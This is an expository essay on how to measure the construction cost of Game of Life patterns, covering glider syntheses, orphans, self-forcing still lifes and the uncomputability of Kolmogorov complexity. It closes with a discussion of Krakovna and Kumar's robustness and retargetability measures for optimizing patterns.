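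A price modelled on Kt adds the logarithm of the time to the number of bits, and falls between these extremes. The following figures leave out the fixed cost of the machine and assume that it spends most of its time reading instructions:

| What the price counts | n bits stored in a distance | n bits stored in a row of boats and blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Gliders | at most 15 in total | about 2n |
| Bits in the list of gliders | about n | a multiple of n that depends on the code |
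| Bits plus log₂ of the time | about 2n | the same multiple of n, plus about log₂ n |
| Time | about 2ⁿ | about 850n |

Reading n bits stored as a distance takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the logarithm of that is n. Kt therefore counts the instructions twice, once as bits and once as the logarithm of the time. Majerech's complete recipe for a spacefiller, a pattern that expands to cover the plane, has 862,565 bits, so its Kt value would be about 1.7 million. The penalty for time is mild, given that the process would take a number of steps with about 260,000 digits.

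Counting time also changes how seed cost relates to the computer-based measures. One direction is still easy to prove, up to a constant factor. A computer can simulate Life in time that grows only polynomially with the number of steps, so a seed with a low Kt price produces a target with a low Kt.

The problem in the other direction is the search for a synthesis. The search adds nothing if we count only bits, but it may take about 2^b trials to find a synthesis whose list is b bits long. This adds about b to the seed's Kt, as much as putting the synthesis in the program to begin with. For a row of well-separated blocks, the machine doesn't need to search, because it can use the same two-glider recipe for each block. The seed's Kt should then match the row's Kt up to a constant factor, though again this is only a sketch. A delicate still life could be different, because a short, fast program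 might print it even though every synthesis is long and hard to work out from its shape. The existence of such still lifes among the buildable ones is a conjecture, but if they exist, the seed's Kt measures a difficulty of construction that the still life's Kt misses.

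## Patterns that no seed can produce

Seed cost can match description length only for patterns that gliders can build. For other patterns, seed cost either is infinite or depends on which seeds we allow, even when the pattern's description length and logical depth are small.

### Orphans

An orphan has no predecessor, so its glider cost is infinite.

People knew that Life had orphans before anyone had found one, because of a theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill that LifeWiki's *Garden of Eden* explains. A cellular automaton has orphans exactly when two different finite patterns turn into the same pattern in one step. Life meets this condition because a lone live cell and an empty grid both become an empty grid. Roughly speaking, when two patterns turn into the same one, there are too few patterns left to produce all the others.

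Roger Banks and colleagues found the first orphan in 1971, with 226 live cells. According to Flammenkamp's *Garden of Eden / Orphan*, the smallest known orphan is one that Steven Eker discovered in January 2017. It has 88 cells, of which 50 are live and 38 must be dead.

Orphans rarely come up in practice, but cp4space's *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled* reproduces a 1992 email in which Conway pointed out that "almost all configurations ARE orphans". Any pattern that contains an orphan has no predecessor. If each cell were set by a coin toss, a square about six trillion cells on a side would contain one copy of Eker's orphan on average. Because there are other orphans, a smaller square must typically be enough to contain one. So almost every large enough random square has infinite glider cost, although we wanted a measure that gives random patterns low scores. If we accept any filling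 of the square, the cost is zero, because the square can be left empty.

Sometimes a pattern has no predecessor only because of the dead cells around it. *Gardens of Eden in the Game of Life* (2019) proves that if a finite pattern alone on the grid has no predecessor, then the rectangle that holds it, plus a border of four dead cells on each side, is an orphan. The paper also shows that allowing only finite seeds excludes some possible histories, because for some finite targets, certain arrangements of cells occur only in predecessors with infinitely many live cells.

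### Patterns that can occur only early

In 1972 Conway offered $50 for a pattern that has a predecessor but no predecessor two steps back. A forum user called mtve found one in 2016, along with others whose predecessors go two or three steps back but no further. Salo and Törmä then proved that for every n there is a pattern with a predecessor n steps back and none n + 1 steps back.

Their construction uses an agar that they call köynnös, Finnish for "vine". It repeats a tile of six by three cells, and it never changes. It has two useful properties:

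- **Its only predecessor is itself.** A block of 30 by 27 cells of köynnös forces at least 22 by 20 of those cells to have been the same one step earlier.
- **Damage always spreads.** If you change finitely many cells, the disturbed region grows by one column on each side at every step, which is as fast as anything can travel in Life.

Changing one cell of the agar köynnös, running Life for n steps and cutting out a large rectangle around the disturbance gives the pattern for n. For n = 28 the rectangle is 397 cells wide and 503 cells high. This pattern has a predecessor 28 steps back, which is the agar with one cell changed.

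Suppose the rectangle also had a predecessor 29 steps back. The rectangle has a thick frame of undisturbed köynnös agar, so each earlier step must have had a slightly thinner frame. Inside the frame, the disturbance must have been one column narrower on each side at each earlier step. It is at most 57 columns wide at the end, so it was at most one column wide 28 steps earlier and did not exist 29 steps earlier. But undisturbed köynnös never changes, so the rectangle would contain no disturbance at the end, which contradicts how we made it.

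A pattern like this has infinite glider cost. Gliders can approach from arbitrarily far away, so anything they build has predecessors arbitrarily many steps back, which this pattern lacks. The cost is finite if any finite pattern may serve as a seed. Even so, a short program can print the pattern, and its running time grows only polynomially with n.

### Self-forcing patches

Conway also asked in 1972 whether there is a stable pattern whose only predecessor is itself, ignoring "some fading junk some distance away". The 1992 email describes a stronger version, a "Godlike still-life" that must always have existed. Salo and Törmä found one in January 2022.

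The pattern contains a self-forcing patch, which is a finite arrangement of live and dead cells. If a grid contains this patch, every predecessor of that grid must contain it in the same place. The patch must therefore have been present at every earlier step, including the first, so no collision can produce it.

Salo and Törmä found the patch with a SAT solver, a program that takes a list of yes-or-no conditions and either satisfies them all or proves that nothing can. The unknowns are the cells of the predecessor, including a border one cell wide around the patch. The conditions require Life's rule to turn these cells into the patch. The search then works as follows:

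1. Cut a large patch, such as 70 by 70 cells, out of an agar that never changes.
2. Ask the solver for a predecessor of the patch.
3. Ask for another that differs from it, and cross out the cells where the two disagree.
4. Keep asking for predecessors that differ somewhere on the remaining cells, until the solver proves that there are none. Every predecessor now agrees on the cells that remain.
5. Keep only the part of the patch that lies in those cells, and go back to step 2. Stop when a round removes nothing.

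The agar is one of its own predecessors, so any cell on which all the predecessors agree must have the agar's own state. Any patch that survives to the end is therefore self-forcing. Usually no cells survive, and the first agar to leave any was kynnös, which repeats a six-by-six tile. Salo and Törmä then reduced the surviving patch to 584 cells.

Kynnös works partly because every live cell in it has three live neighbours and every dead cell has four. If the predecessor were missing one live cell, a dead cell next to it would have three live neighbours and come to life. If the predecessor had one extra live cell, a live cell next to it would have four and die. A single change always shows up one step later, so a different predecessor would need several changes that hide one another's effects, and the solver proves that no set of changes within the patch does this. In early 2025, 400spartans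 confirmed in *Stable patterns which are not glider-constructible* that every known self-forcing patch in a still life comes from an agar with these neighbour counts, though there is no proof that all such patches must.

The patch needs extra live cells around it to keep its edge from changing. According to LifeWiki, the first complete still life had 374 live cells. Within a day others reduced this to 334 and then 306, which Oscar Cunningham proved to be the minimum for that patch. 400spartans then found smaller patches, which lowered the record to 278 live cells in September 2023, 236 in March 2024, 184 in September 2024, 162 in January 2025 and 154 in April 2025.

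The patch inside the 154-cell still life has 252 cells, of which 111 are live. An earlier version had 251, but in July 2026 Keith Amling's solver found a predecessor that differed from it in one cell. Adding one dead cell to the patch fixed this. The still life was unbuildable all along, because it also contains a larger self-forcing patch.

The other 43 live cells are outside the 252-cell patch, and nobody has shown that they must always have been there too. A post in the forum thread *Unproven conjectures* suggests a stricter form of Conway's question, in which the patch must be a still life when every cell outside it is dead. The known examples do not settle that version.

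Self-forcing patches can also wall off a region. Salo and Törmä describe a ring of kynnös, at least 22 cells thick, that stays stable around an empty interior. If the ring is present at some step, it was present at every earlier step, so whatever is inside has developed in isolation. The interior has finitely many possible states, so a pattern can occur arbitrarily late only if its interior repeats.

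A glider gun and a long counter can be placed inside so that the counter eventually sends a glider into the wall. The state just before impact never recurs, so there is a latest step at which it can occur, but that step can be extremely late. Adam Goucher first pointed this out. With 752 counting devices in a row, the ring is less than 900 cells across and the latest step is more than 2^1,500 steps after the start.

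### Impossible or just undiscovered

Gliders can build every still life of up to 23 cells, so the smallest unbuildable one has at least 24 cells. It has at most 154. Any still life that contains a self-forcing patch is unbuildable, but others could be unbuildable for some other reason.

The smallest piece of kynnös is a block surrounded by four snakes (six-cell still lifes), for a total of 28 cells. According to LifeWiki's *Unique father problem/Smaller snakeblock agar patches*, enthusiasts first built it with 20 gliders in 2022 and later with 16. They have no recipe for any larger piece, and none can exist for a piece that contains the self-forcing patch. Some of the pieces in between may be buildable, but no method can keep extending them one column at a time, because it would eventually have to build an impossible piece.

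The moderator Dave Greene's favourite conjecture is that a still life could be unbuildable for another reason. It might form only when 137 gliders hit three copies of a large spaceship that gliders cannot build. Such a still life would have infinitely many ancestors and no self-forcing patch, but its glider cost would still be infinite. The cost would be finite if we also allowed that spaceship as a raw material.

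Nobody has proved that any spaceship is unbuildable. A forum member suggested that gliders can build all of them, because you can always trace a spaceship back to a time when the region it now occupies was empty. Greene replied that a moving patch might force its own presence at each earlier point along its path. Törmä had searched for moving agars that force themselves in this way, but reported in 2022 finding none for the two simplest directions of movement.

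### Infinite targets

A finite seed has only finitely many live cells in every generation, so any agar with infinitely many live cells, such as chicken wire, has infinite seed cost, even if its description is short.

One way to repair the measure is to accept any seed whose history converges to the target x. Salo and Törmä use a standard notion of distance in which two grids are close if they agree on a large square around a fixed point. A seed s converges to x if, for every finite window, Fᵗ(s) matches x in that window from some time onward. The repaired cost of x is the lowest cost of any seed that converges to it.

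Spacefillers nearly do this. They are finite patterns that grow in every direction and fill the space behind their edges with an agar, typically alternating lines of live and dead cells. Apart from any flaw near the centre, such an agar has a finite cost under this definition. A spacefiller that produced chicken wire would need a different kind of growing edge.

The repaired definition has several consequences:

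- Gliders that fly away no longer count as debris, because they eventually leave every window.
- A seed converges to at most one grid, so the machine that builds everything does not make every target cheap again.
- Only a pattern that never changes can be the target. If Fᵗ(s) converges to x, then one step later it converges to F(x), so x and F(x) must be the same. For an agar that repeats every two steps, we have to look only at every second step.
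- A grid filled by coin tosses almost certainly still has infinite cost, because there are far more infinite grids than finite seeds.

No finite seed can converge to kynnös either. If one did, each copy of the self-forcing patch would appear at some step, so it must have been in the seed already. Kynnös contains infinitely many separate copies, so the seed would be infinite. The lined agar and kynnös both have very short descriptions, but of the two, a finite seed can spread only the lined agar across the plane.

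Cost per unit area, another possible repair, cannot rank agars whose pieces are buildable. This measure is the value that a square piece's cost divided by its area approaches as the piece grows. Fifteen gliders can build any buildable piece, so if we count gliders, the ratio approaches zero for all these agars. It also approaches zero if we count the bits in the seed, because describing a larger piece of a periodic pattern takes only enough extra bits to record the new size. For kynnös, the ratio is infinite if seeds must be gliders. If seeds can be any finite pattern and we count live cells, it approaches 4/9, the proportion of kynnös that is live, because the seed must contain almost the whole piece.

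We could instead keep the full list of how many gliders it takes to build a piece of each size, which is more informative. For kynnös, the number is at most 16 for the smallest piece, unknown for some larger sizes, and infinite beyond those. However, a piece cut from an agar is usually unstable at its edges, so we have to choose a border. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (2023) lists as an open problem whether every finite part of an infinite unchanging pattern also occurs in a finite still life. If not, some agars have pieces that no border can stabilize.

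### Two patterns that cannot both last

A result from September 2026 shows that the sum of the costs of a pattern's parts is not, in general, an upper bound on the cost of the whole pattern. It is an upper bound for two buildable still lifes that are far apart, if neither blocks the other's gliders, because we can build one after the other.

In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) construct a pattern U with 3,959 cells. Let V be U rotated by a quarter-turn. U and V each occur in some grid that has predecessors arbitrarily far back, but no such grid contains both, however far apart they are.

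U contains part of a vertical lane three cells wide, whose rows repeat as 000, 001, 001, 101, where 1 is a live cell. It also contains four copies of the self-forcing kynnös patch, which help to force U to have been present two steps earlier, four steps earlier, and so on. The ends of the lane force it to have been longer in the past, by four rows at each end for every four steps back. V does the same with a horizontal lane. If both patterns are in one grid, then far enough back the two lanes must have crossed.

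They can't cross, because they would need different cells in the same place. The middle column of the vertical lane is always dead, and so is the middle row of the horizontal one. To agree with the horizontal lane, the vertical lane must have its 000 row in the middle of the crossing, which determines the rows on either side. The same reasoning determines the horizontal lane's columns. The two lanes then require these squares:

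```
vertical lane     horizontal lane
    101                101
    000                000
    001                100
```

The bottom corners do not match. The rest depends on two local facts, that U forces itself and that the lane must grow. Gan and colleagues checked each fact by computer, using two different methods.

They also prove a version for a finite number of steps. For any t that is a multiple of four, U and V cannot both be present t steps after the start if the offset between them, measured from the centres of their lanes, is at most t + 20 cells both horizontally and vertically. If they are a million cells apart, they can therefore both be present only for roughly the first million steps.

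Suppose we want the pattern to be present after 1,000 steps, and we allow any finite seed. A large enough finite piece of the infinite grid that contains U works as a seed, because changes at its edge take time to reach the middle. U and V therefore each have a finite cost. But if their offset is less than about 1,000 cells, the pair has an infinite cost. No correction for distance or shared parts can make the sum of the two finite costs equal the cost of the pair.

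The same theorem limits how long a finite seed can maintain even one of them. For U to be present after t steps, the seed must contain a lane of 2t + 44 rows that averages one live cell per row. For 1,000 steps, the seed needs at least 2,044 live cells. This minimum grows without limit as t increases, so no finite seed can keep producing U forever.

### Whether infinity is the right answer

An infinite cost for the 154-cell still life is correct for anything working inside the grid, because no machine could have built it, regardless of the machine's size or how long it ran. If the still life sits beside a machine, the machine should not be credited with it, because the self-forcing patch was there at the first step. No agent inside Life can therefore earn the infinite score.

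An infinite cost is plainly wrong for a designer who chooses the first step, because the designer can place the still life or an orphan directly. If we allow every finite pattern as a seed, these targets have finite costs, at most 154 live cells for the still life and 50 for Eker's orphan, far fewer than the 846,278 in Gemini. The infinite cost is still right if we want to measure work done inside the world rather than before it began, so we have to decide which to measure before choosing the seeds.

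Even inside the grid, an infinite score is not very informative. The still life has infinite cost whether it is alone, next to a block or next to Gemini, although adding Gemini is far harder than adding a block. We can distinguish these cases by treating the self-forcing patch as part of the surroundings and measuring only what it takes to add the rest. A penalty for each wrong cell, as in the LEDAS contest, would also give finite scores.

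Some of these infinities depend on Life losing information. A reversible automaton has no orphans, because every grid has exactly one predecessor, but it can still have self-forcing patches. For example, if the rule is that nothing ever changes, every patch forces itself, because it must have been there from the start.

Description length and logical depth are finite for all the finite patterns in this table because the computer that prints a pattern does not have to produce it under Life's rule:

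| Target | Description length | Logical depth | Cost in gliders | Cost in live cells, any finite seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eker's orphan | at most about 100 bits | at most the printing time, at high significance | infinite | at most 50 |
| Köynnös rectangle with a 28-step limit | short | at most the time to simulate 28 steps, at moderate significance | infinite | at most about 90,000 |
| 154-cell still life | at most about 510 bits | at most the printing time, at high significance | infinite | at most 154 |
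| Kynnös, whole plane | very short | shallow in every finite piece | infinite, even with convergence | infinite, even with convergence |
| Chicken wire, whole plane | very short | shallow in every finite piece | infinite, unless a seed converges to it | infinite, unless a seed converges to it |

The bound of 510 bits comes from the still life's box of 23 by 22 cells and improves on the earlier bound of 3,200 bits for a larger example. The köynnös rectangle shows most clearly what these two measures miss. A laptop can print it almost at once from a short program, but the rectangle cannot appear in Life after the 28th step.

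## What can and cannot be computed

Most of the description lengths given so far are upper bounds, such as the 510 bits for the 154-cell still life. No general method can turn them into exact values, and the reason resembles an old puzzle about naming numbers. "The smallest number that nobody can name in fewer than twenty words" is a phrase of twelve words, yet it seems to name that number. In English this is only a paradox, because "name" is vague. If we replace names with programs, it becomes a proof that no algorithm computes K:

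1. Suppose a program of k bits could calculate K(x) for every string x.
2. Put it inside a longer program that goes through all strings in order, calculates K for each, and prints the first one whose K is at least m.
3. The longer program takes about k bits, plus about log₂ m bits to write down m, plus a constant.
4. If m is large enough, this total is less than m. A program shorter than m bits then prints a string that no program shorter than m bits can print, which is impossible.

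If k were 10,000, setting m to a million would already produce the contradiction.

The proof also rules out weaker algorithms. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, shows that no algorithm can give the right K for infinitely many strings, even if it is allowed to give no answer for the others. An algorithm also can't estimate K with a guaranteed margin of error. If its estimates were always within 100 bits, we could subtract 100 from them to get lower bounds on K, and step 2 works with lower bounds too.

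### Approaching K from above

We can approach K(x) from above by running every program up to slightly longer than x for t steps and noting the length of the shortest one that has printed x. This length never rises as t increases, and after finitely many steps it equals K(x). But we can't tell when that has happened, because a shorter program that is still running might later print x.

Knowing x can be almost no help in working out K(x). Vitányi cites a proof that for every length n, there are n-bit strings x for which specifying K(x) takes about log₂ n bits even when x is given, about as many as it takes to specify an arbitrary number up to n. However, a fast algorithm can turn any x into a fairly short list of programs, at least one of which prints x and is within a constant number of bits of the shortest program that does. Picking out that program is difficult because some programs on the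 list may run forever.

### Chaitin's limit on proofs

Chaitin showed that we also cannot prove a lower bound on K for any particular pattern, except for small bounds. Suppose a consistent formal system has proofs that a computer can check, as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, does. A program can go through all possible proofs until it finds one that K(x) is greater than m for some x, and then print that x. The program consists of a proof checker and the number m, so for large m it is much shorter than m bits. If it printed x, K(x) would be less than m, which contradicts the proof. The system therefore has a limit L such that it cannot prove K(x) is greater than L for any specific string x.

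*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives an example in which L is 5,000 bits for ZFC. Nearly all strings of 6,000 bits have a K above 5,000, but ZFC could not prove this for any of them. According to *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016), an algorithm can compute a suitable L from the axioms, but no single algorithm can produce a string whose K is above L for every such set of axioms. In the ZFC example, 6,000 coin tosses would almost certainly produce such a string.

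Chaitin also took the complexity of a formal system as a measure of its power. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) notes that several logicians have criticized this interpretation. The theorem does not depend on it.

The best upper bound so far for Gemini is about 5 million bits. If L is 5,000, nobody can ever prove with the standard axioms that Gemini needs more than 5,000 bits. The same limit applies to the random 100-by-100 square. We can be confident that its K is close to 10,000 because we know how the square was made, but we can't prove it from the square itself.

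### Logical depth

The logical depth of x at significance level zero is the running time of the fastest shortest program for x. It is uncomputable, because if we could compute it, we could run all programs for that long and find K(x), the length of the shortest program. *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and colleagues, 2013) gives an upper limit based on the Busy Beaver function BB(n), the longest time that any program of up to n bits runs before stopping. A shortest program for an n-bit string runs for at most about BB(n) steps, with n increased by a small logarithmic term. But BB grows faster than any computable function, so this limit can't be used to calculate depth.

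Even so, we can sometimes prove that an object is deep. Suppose we know a 1,000-bit program that prints x after a trillion steps. We can then run every program of up to 1,100 bits for a billion steps. If none of them prints x, the depth of x at 100 bits of significance is more than a billion steps. We don't need to know K(x), because it is at most 1,000, so the test includes every program within 100 bits of the shortest. The test is finite, but no real computer could run 2^1,100 programs.

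Proving that something is shallow is harder. We would need a fast program and a proof that it is within s bits of the shortest, which requires proving a lower bound on K. Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof for complicated patterns. Almost every random square is shallow, but if L is 5,000, ZFC can't prove that any particular random square of 10,000 cells is shallow at 100 bits of significance.

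### Seed cost

To estimate seed cost, we can run seeds instead of programs. In round k, we run the first k allowed seeds for k steps each. Whenever a seed becomes the target, that seed's cost is an upper bound on the target's seed cost, and the lowest bound found so far eventually reaches it. If no seed becomes the target, the search never ends.

To prove that a cost is the minimum, we have to rule out every seed with a lower cost. This is easy for a seed that settles into still lifes, oscillators and departing gliders, because we then know its whole future. Other seeds might keep changing forever, and we can't always tell whether they will eventually become the target. Salo and Törmä point out that deciding whether one finite pattern ever turns into another is as hard as the halting problem, so no algorithm can decide it for all pairs. If the first pattern does turn into the second, though,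 running it will eventually show this.

The known computers in Life don't freeze when they halt, so a commenter on HeliumHydride's post *All 23-Bit Still Lifes Are Glider Constructible* doubted that this kind of result applies to still lifes. But Adam Goucher has shown that Life can simulate any two-dimensional cellular automaton so that empty simulated cells are empty in Life too. A simulated computer can therefore erase its memory and then itself when it halts, leaving an empty grid.

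If we measure a seed by the bits needed to list its gliders, the sketched equality with K would also make seed cost uncomputable. An algorithm for seed cost would let us compute K to within a constant for every buildable still life. The naming argument shows that this is impossible, even for a simple infinite family such as spaced-out rows of blocks. The argument does not cover the number of gliders needed, which is either at most 15 or infinite.

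With a finite set of seeds and a time limit, we can compute the cost exactly. For example, a 5-by-5 box has 2²⁵ fillings, or about 34 million, and a laptop can run each of them for 1,000 steps. Without those limits, the result is only an upper bound. A 10-by-10 box has about 10³⁰ fillings, too many to run. We also can't compute a long enough time limit in general, because that would let us decide whether any seed ever becomes a given target, which is undecidable.

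### What small collisions prove

All 71 two-glider collisions settle, so the list of their products is complete. Six of the products are single still lifes: the block, boat, beehive, loaf, eater and pond. LifeWiki lists eleven other still lifes with known three-glider recipes, including the tub, barge, mango and paperclip. Two gliders cannot make any of these, so three is the minimum for each. The minimum number of gliders is therefore proven for 17 still lifes, out of about 2.8 million with recipes.

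Extending the proof to three gliders is harder. An early post in the forum thread *Enumerating Three-Glider Collisions* points out that most two-glider collisions settle within a few dozen steps, so a computer can try every way a third glider could interfere before they do. In the infinitely many remaining cases, the third glider hits a glider that the first collision sent out. If that happens far from the other debris, the hit is one of the 71 two-glider collisions, though its products may fly back and strike the debris. A complete classification may therefore be possible, but nobody has published one.

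In the same thread in 2024, confocaloid counted 453,040 collisions in the existing database. Dave Greene suspected that some were missing, because nobody knew exactly what limits its compiler had used. Confocaloid suggested listing the collisions in order of size, so that the list would be complete up to whatever size it had reached. Even an unfinished list could then prove that no three-glider collision below that size makes a given object.

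### Working backward

We can search backward from the target for predecessors instead of running seeds forward. For a finite pattern, only the cells in and immediately around it one step earlier can affect it. The search can therefore always be completed in principle, but it can take a very long time. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* proves that deciding whether a finite pattern is an orphan, meaning that it has no predecessor, is coNP-complete.

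A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer. The question "does this pattern have a predecessor?" is in NP, because we can check a proposed predecessor by running Life for one step. It is also NP-complete, like computing the assembly index. Asking whether a pattern is an orphan, meaning that it has no predecessor, swaps the "yes" and "no" answers, which puts that question in coNP. As far as anyone knows, some orphans have no short proof that they are orphans.

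The proof builds logic circuits in Life. A line of live cells two cells thick acts as a wire. Other pieces force any predecessor of the wire to repeat every three cells along its length. The repeating pattern can start at any of three positions, two of which stand for 0 and 1. Further pieces join wires, cross them and act as logic gates, and each component fits in a tile of 450 by 450 cells. The finished pattern has a predecessor exactly when some choice of signals satisfies the circuit. Going back one step in Life can therefore be as hard as solving any such circuit.

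The same components can represent Wang tiles, which are squares whose colored edges must match their neighbors'. Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no algorithm can decide whether a given set of Wang tiles can cover the plane, so no algorithm can decide whether a given periodic Life pattern has a predecessor. If the pattern has no predecessor, some finite piece of it is an orphan, and a search will eventually find that piece. If it does have one, we may never be able to confirm it, because the predecessor need not be periodic. The paper's example, whose repeating tile is 6,210 by 37,800 cells, has predecessors, but none of them is periodic.

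Some periodic patterns have predecessors, but no program can print any of them, even piece by piece. For others, every n-by-n square in every predecessor has a description length at least proportional to n. A target that repeats one finite tile can therefore require a starting grid that no program can generate, if at least one step must pass before the target appears.

Salo and Törmä's result about longer histories concerns two patterns, p and q, that fill the same region of the grid. The region's extent is at most polynomial in the size of the input. They prove that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether the rest of the grid can be filled so that p turns into q in that region after some number of steps. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Their proof uses a self-forcing wall to shield a simulated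 computer from outside interference. They don't give an upper limit on the difficulty, so the problem could be even harder.

| Question about Life | What people have proved |
|---|---|
| Is this finite pattern an orphan? | coNP-complete |
| Does this periodic pattern have a predecessor? | Undecidable, but a search can confirm "no" |
| Does this periodic pattern have a periodic predecessor? | Undecidable, but a search can confirm "yes" |
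| Can p turn into q in this region, with any surroundings? | PSPACE-hard |
| Does this finite pattern, alone on the grid, ever turn into that one? | Undecidable, but a search can confirm "yes" |
| Does this periodic pattern ever turn into that one? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can this finite pattern occur arbitrarily late? | PSPACE-hard, possibly undecidable |

### Is buildability decidable?

No one appears to know whether an algorithm can decide if gliders can build a given still life. A commenter on HeliumHydride's post asked this and got no definite answer. The difficulty is in confirming that a still life can't be built, since a search through all glider syntheses will eventually find a way to build it if there is one.

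The only known way to prove that a still life cannot be built is to find a self-forcing patch in it. Salo and Törmä show that a computer can find the largest such patch in any finite region of a still life, using a number of SAT-solver calls that grows polynomially with the region's size. We could therefore run two searches at once, one for a synthesis and the other for a self-forcing patch in larger and larger regions. If every unbuildable still life contains such a patch, one of the searches will always succeed, so buildability is decidable.

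Another commenter thought that other kinds of unbuildable still life must exist, since the inside of a still life can be arbitrarily complicated while gliders can reach only its surface. Greene's conjecture about a still life that requires an unbuildable spaceship also suggests this. Neither is a proof, and even if they are right, some other test might still decide the question.

### Compression programs and decompression times

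The size of a compressed file, plus the length of the program that unpacks it, is an upper bound on K. Vitányi accepts this bound as an estimate for everyday data, assuming that a good compressor can find most of the regularities in such data. That assumption often fails in Life. If a small pattern leaves a hundred scattered cells after 1,000 steps, a ZIP program would need roughly 800 bits to encode them because it can't detect how they were produced.

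Compression programs are also of little use for objects as small as a block, because the file format takes up more room than the object. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, ran huge numbers of very small Turing machines, which are simple idealized computers, and counted how often they produced each string. The coding theorem then converts these frequencies into description lengths. A machine with four internal states that runs for more than 107 steps will never stop, so the counts for four states are exact. Nobody then knew the limit for five states, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off.

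Vitányi objects that the coding theorem holds only up to a constant, which is probably much more than 100 bits, while the estimates are for description lengths below about 20 bits. The error could therefore be far larger than the length being estimated, in either direction. The frequencies may still be useful for comparing strings on those machines.

Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010) estimated the logical depth of pictures in *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* by compressing them as tightly as they could and timing their decompression. Their main test used 56 black-and-white images, from faces and circuit boards to fractals and random dots. They call the decompression time a lower bound on depth, but the definition of depth doesn't guarantee this. If the compressed file is close to the shortest description, its decompression time is an upper bound, because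 a program of similar length might be faster. If the file is much longer than the shortest description, its decompression time may be far below the true depth.

For deep objects, the second error, underestimating depth, is more likely. Ordinary compression formats are designed to decompress quickly, so they miss regularities that take a long computation to produce. An ordinary compressor would treat an image of the digits of pi as noise, and the resulting file would decompress almost at once.

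### SAT solvers and synthesis searches

A SAT solver that finishes introduces no bias, since it either finds a predecessor or proves that none exists. Salo and Törmä found that general-purpose constraint solvers often failed to find even one predecessor, whereas SAT solvers could go back several steps. But the orphan problem is coNP-complete, so some patterns will probably always take too long.

Running Life for one step can confirm a predecessor that the solver finds, but a claim that no predecessor exists is harder to check. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* depends on such claims for its circuit components, and simpler search programs could confirm only the most obvious ones. The mistaken 251-cell self-forcing patch shows why a second solver is worth using.

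A solver can show that a target is unbuildable by finding that it has no predecessor some number of steps back. Finding a predecessor does not show that the target is buildable, because the target may still have no ancestors further back, or none that consist of approaching gliders.

Synthesis searches give only upper bounds on the cost, so they may overestimate it. The lowest and highest recorded costs among 22-cell still lifes are 4 and 123 gliders, but the only proven lower bound for both patterns is 3. Nobody has therefore proved that the pattern with the 123-glider recipe costs more than the one with the 4-glider recipe.

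## What construction cost says about agents

So far we have considered only the construction costs of finished patterns. But Yudkowsky wanted his improbability measure to help us recognize minds, and a mind is a process that keeps working after it comes into existence. A pattern with a low construction cost can be good at bringing something about, and a pattern with a high one may do nothing. We therefore need to measure what a pattern does separately from its construction cost.

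### Patterns that recover

In the essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of target states from a much wider set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. This definition doesn't refer to cost or improbability. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, but a satellite doesn't, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it never returns to the old one. Flint's proposed measures for grading such systems include robustness, which is how much disturbance the system can withstand, and retargetability, which is whether a small change would give it a different target.

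*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, defines robustness and retargetability precisely. The paper calls a pattern's surroundings its context. A pattern p is robust for a target set P, within a set of contexts C, if the run reaches P when p is inserted into every context in C, one at a time. The pattern is retargetable for a collection of targets if, for each target, some slightly altered version of p is robust within C.

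An eater is robust in this sense. Its target is a grid that contains only the eater, and the contexts are grids with gliders approaching along the right lane. Each glider distorts the eater for a few steps and disappears, and then the eater regains its shape. Two gliders are enough to build an eater. The 22-cell still life with the highest recorded construction cost takes 123 gliders, and the 154-cell still life that no gliders can build has an infinite cost, but both only stay where they are.

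Krakovna and Kumar's examples of retargetability are a glider gun, which you can rotate to fire into a different quarter of the grid, and a computer built in Life, which you can give a different input. They suspect that retargetability conflicts with robustness. If a small change to the computer's input gives it a new target, then anything around it that can change the input can divert it from its old target.

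Whether a pattern is robust depends on which disturbances we count. Krakovna and Kumar list the block as not an optimizing system because it is easy to disrupt. But the block re-forms in one step if you remove one of its four cells, while adding a live cell against one of its sides leaves every cell dead after four steps.

At first they counted the empty grid as an optimizing system too, because scattered cells with too few neighbours die and leave it empty again. They then realized that every finite pattern passes the same test, since scattered cells in the empty space around it also die. They corrected the post and remarked that such a criterion is not very interesting.

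One way to repair the criterion is to ask what would have happened without the pattern. An eater contributes nothing to the death of a lone cell, because the cell would have died anyway. The eater does get credit for removing a glider, because the glider would otherwise have flown on forever.

### What a machine saves

We can measure that contribution in gliders. One glider can destroy another in a collision that leaves nothing behind, so clearing ten gliders from a lane one at a time takes ten more. Two gliders can instead build an eater in the lane, which clears all ten.

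For a machine m and a target x, let the conditional cost be

C(x | m) = the smallest c(s) among seeds s that lead to x when m is already on the grid.

The machine's saving is then C(x) − C(x | m), the amount by which its presence lowers the target's construction cost. The target has to appear at an agreed site that starts out empty. Otherwise every pattern would be a perfect machine for making itself, because it is already there. With this rule, an ordinary still life saves nothing on a second copy of itself, whereas a self-replicating machine that leaves its original intact reduces the cost of the second copy to zero.

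Krakovna and Kumar's definitions fit this scheme. If a pattern is robust for a target in some context, the target's conditional cost in that context is zero, because the run reaches it with nothing added. If a pattern is retargetable, the conditional cost of each target in the collection is small. Krakovna and Kumar left open how to measure the size of the alteration, and its construction cost is a natural candidate.

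A machine's saving on a single target can't exceed the machine's own price. To see why, suppose gliders can build m and we let m stay on the grid afterwards. One way to make x from nothing is to build m first and then send in the seed that makes it produce x. As long as the two sets of gliders don't get in each other's way,

C(x) ≤ C(m) + C(x | m).

This holds exactly if we count gliders, but if we count bits, we have to add a few to record the delay between the two sets.

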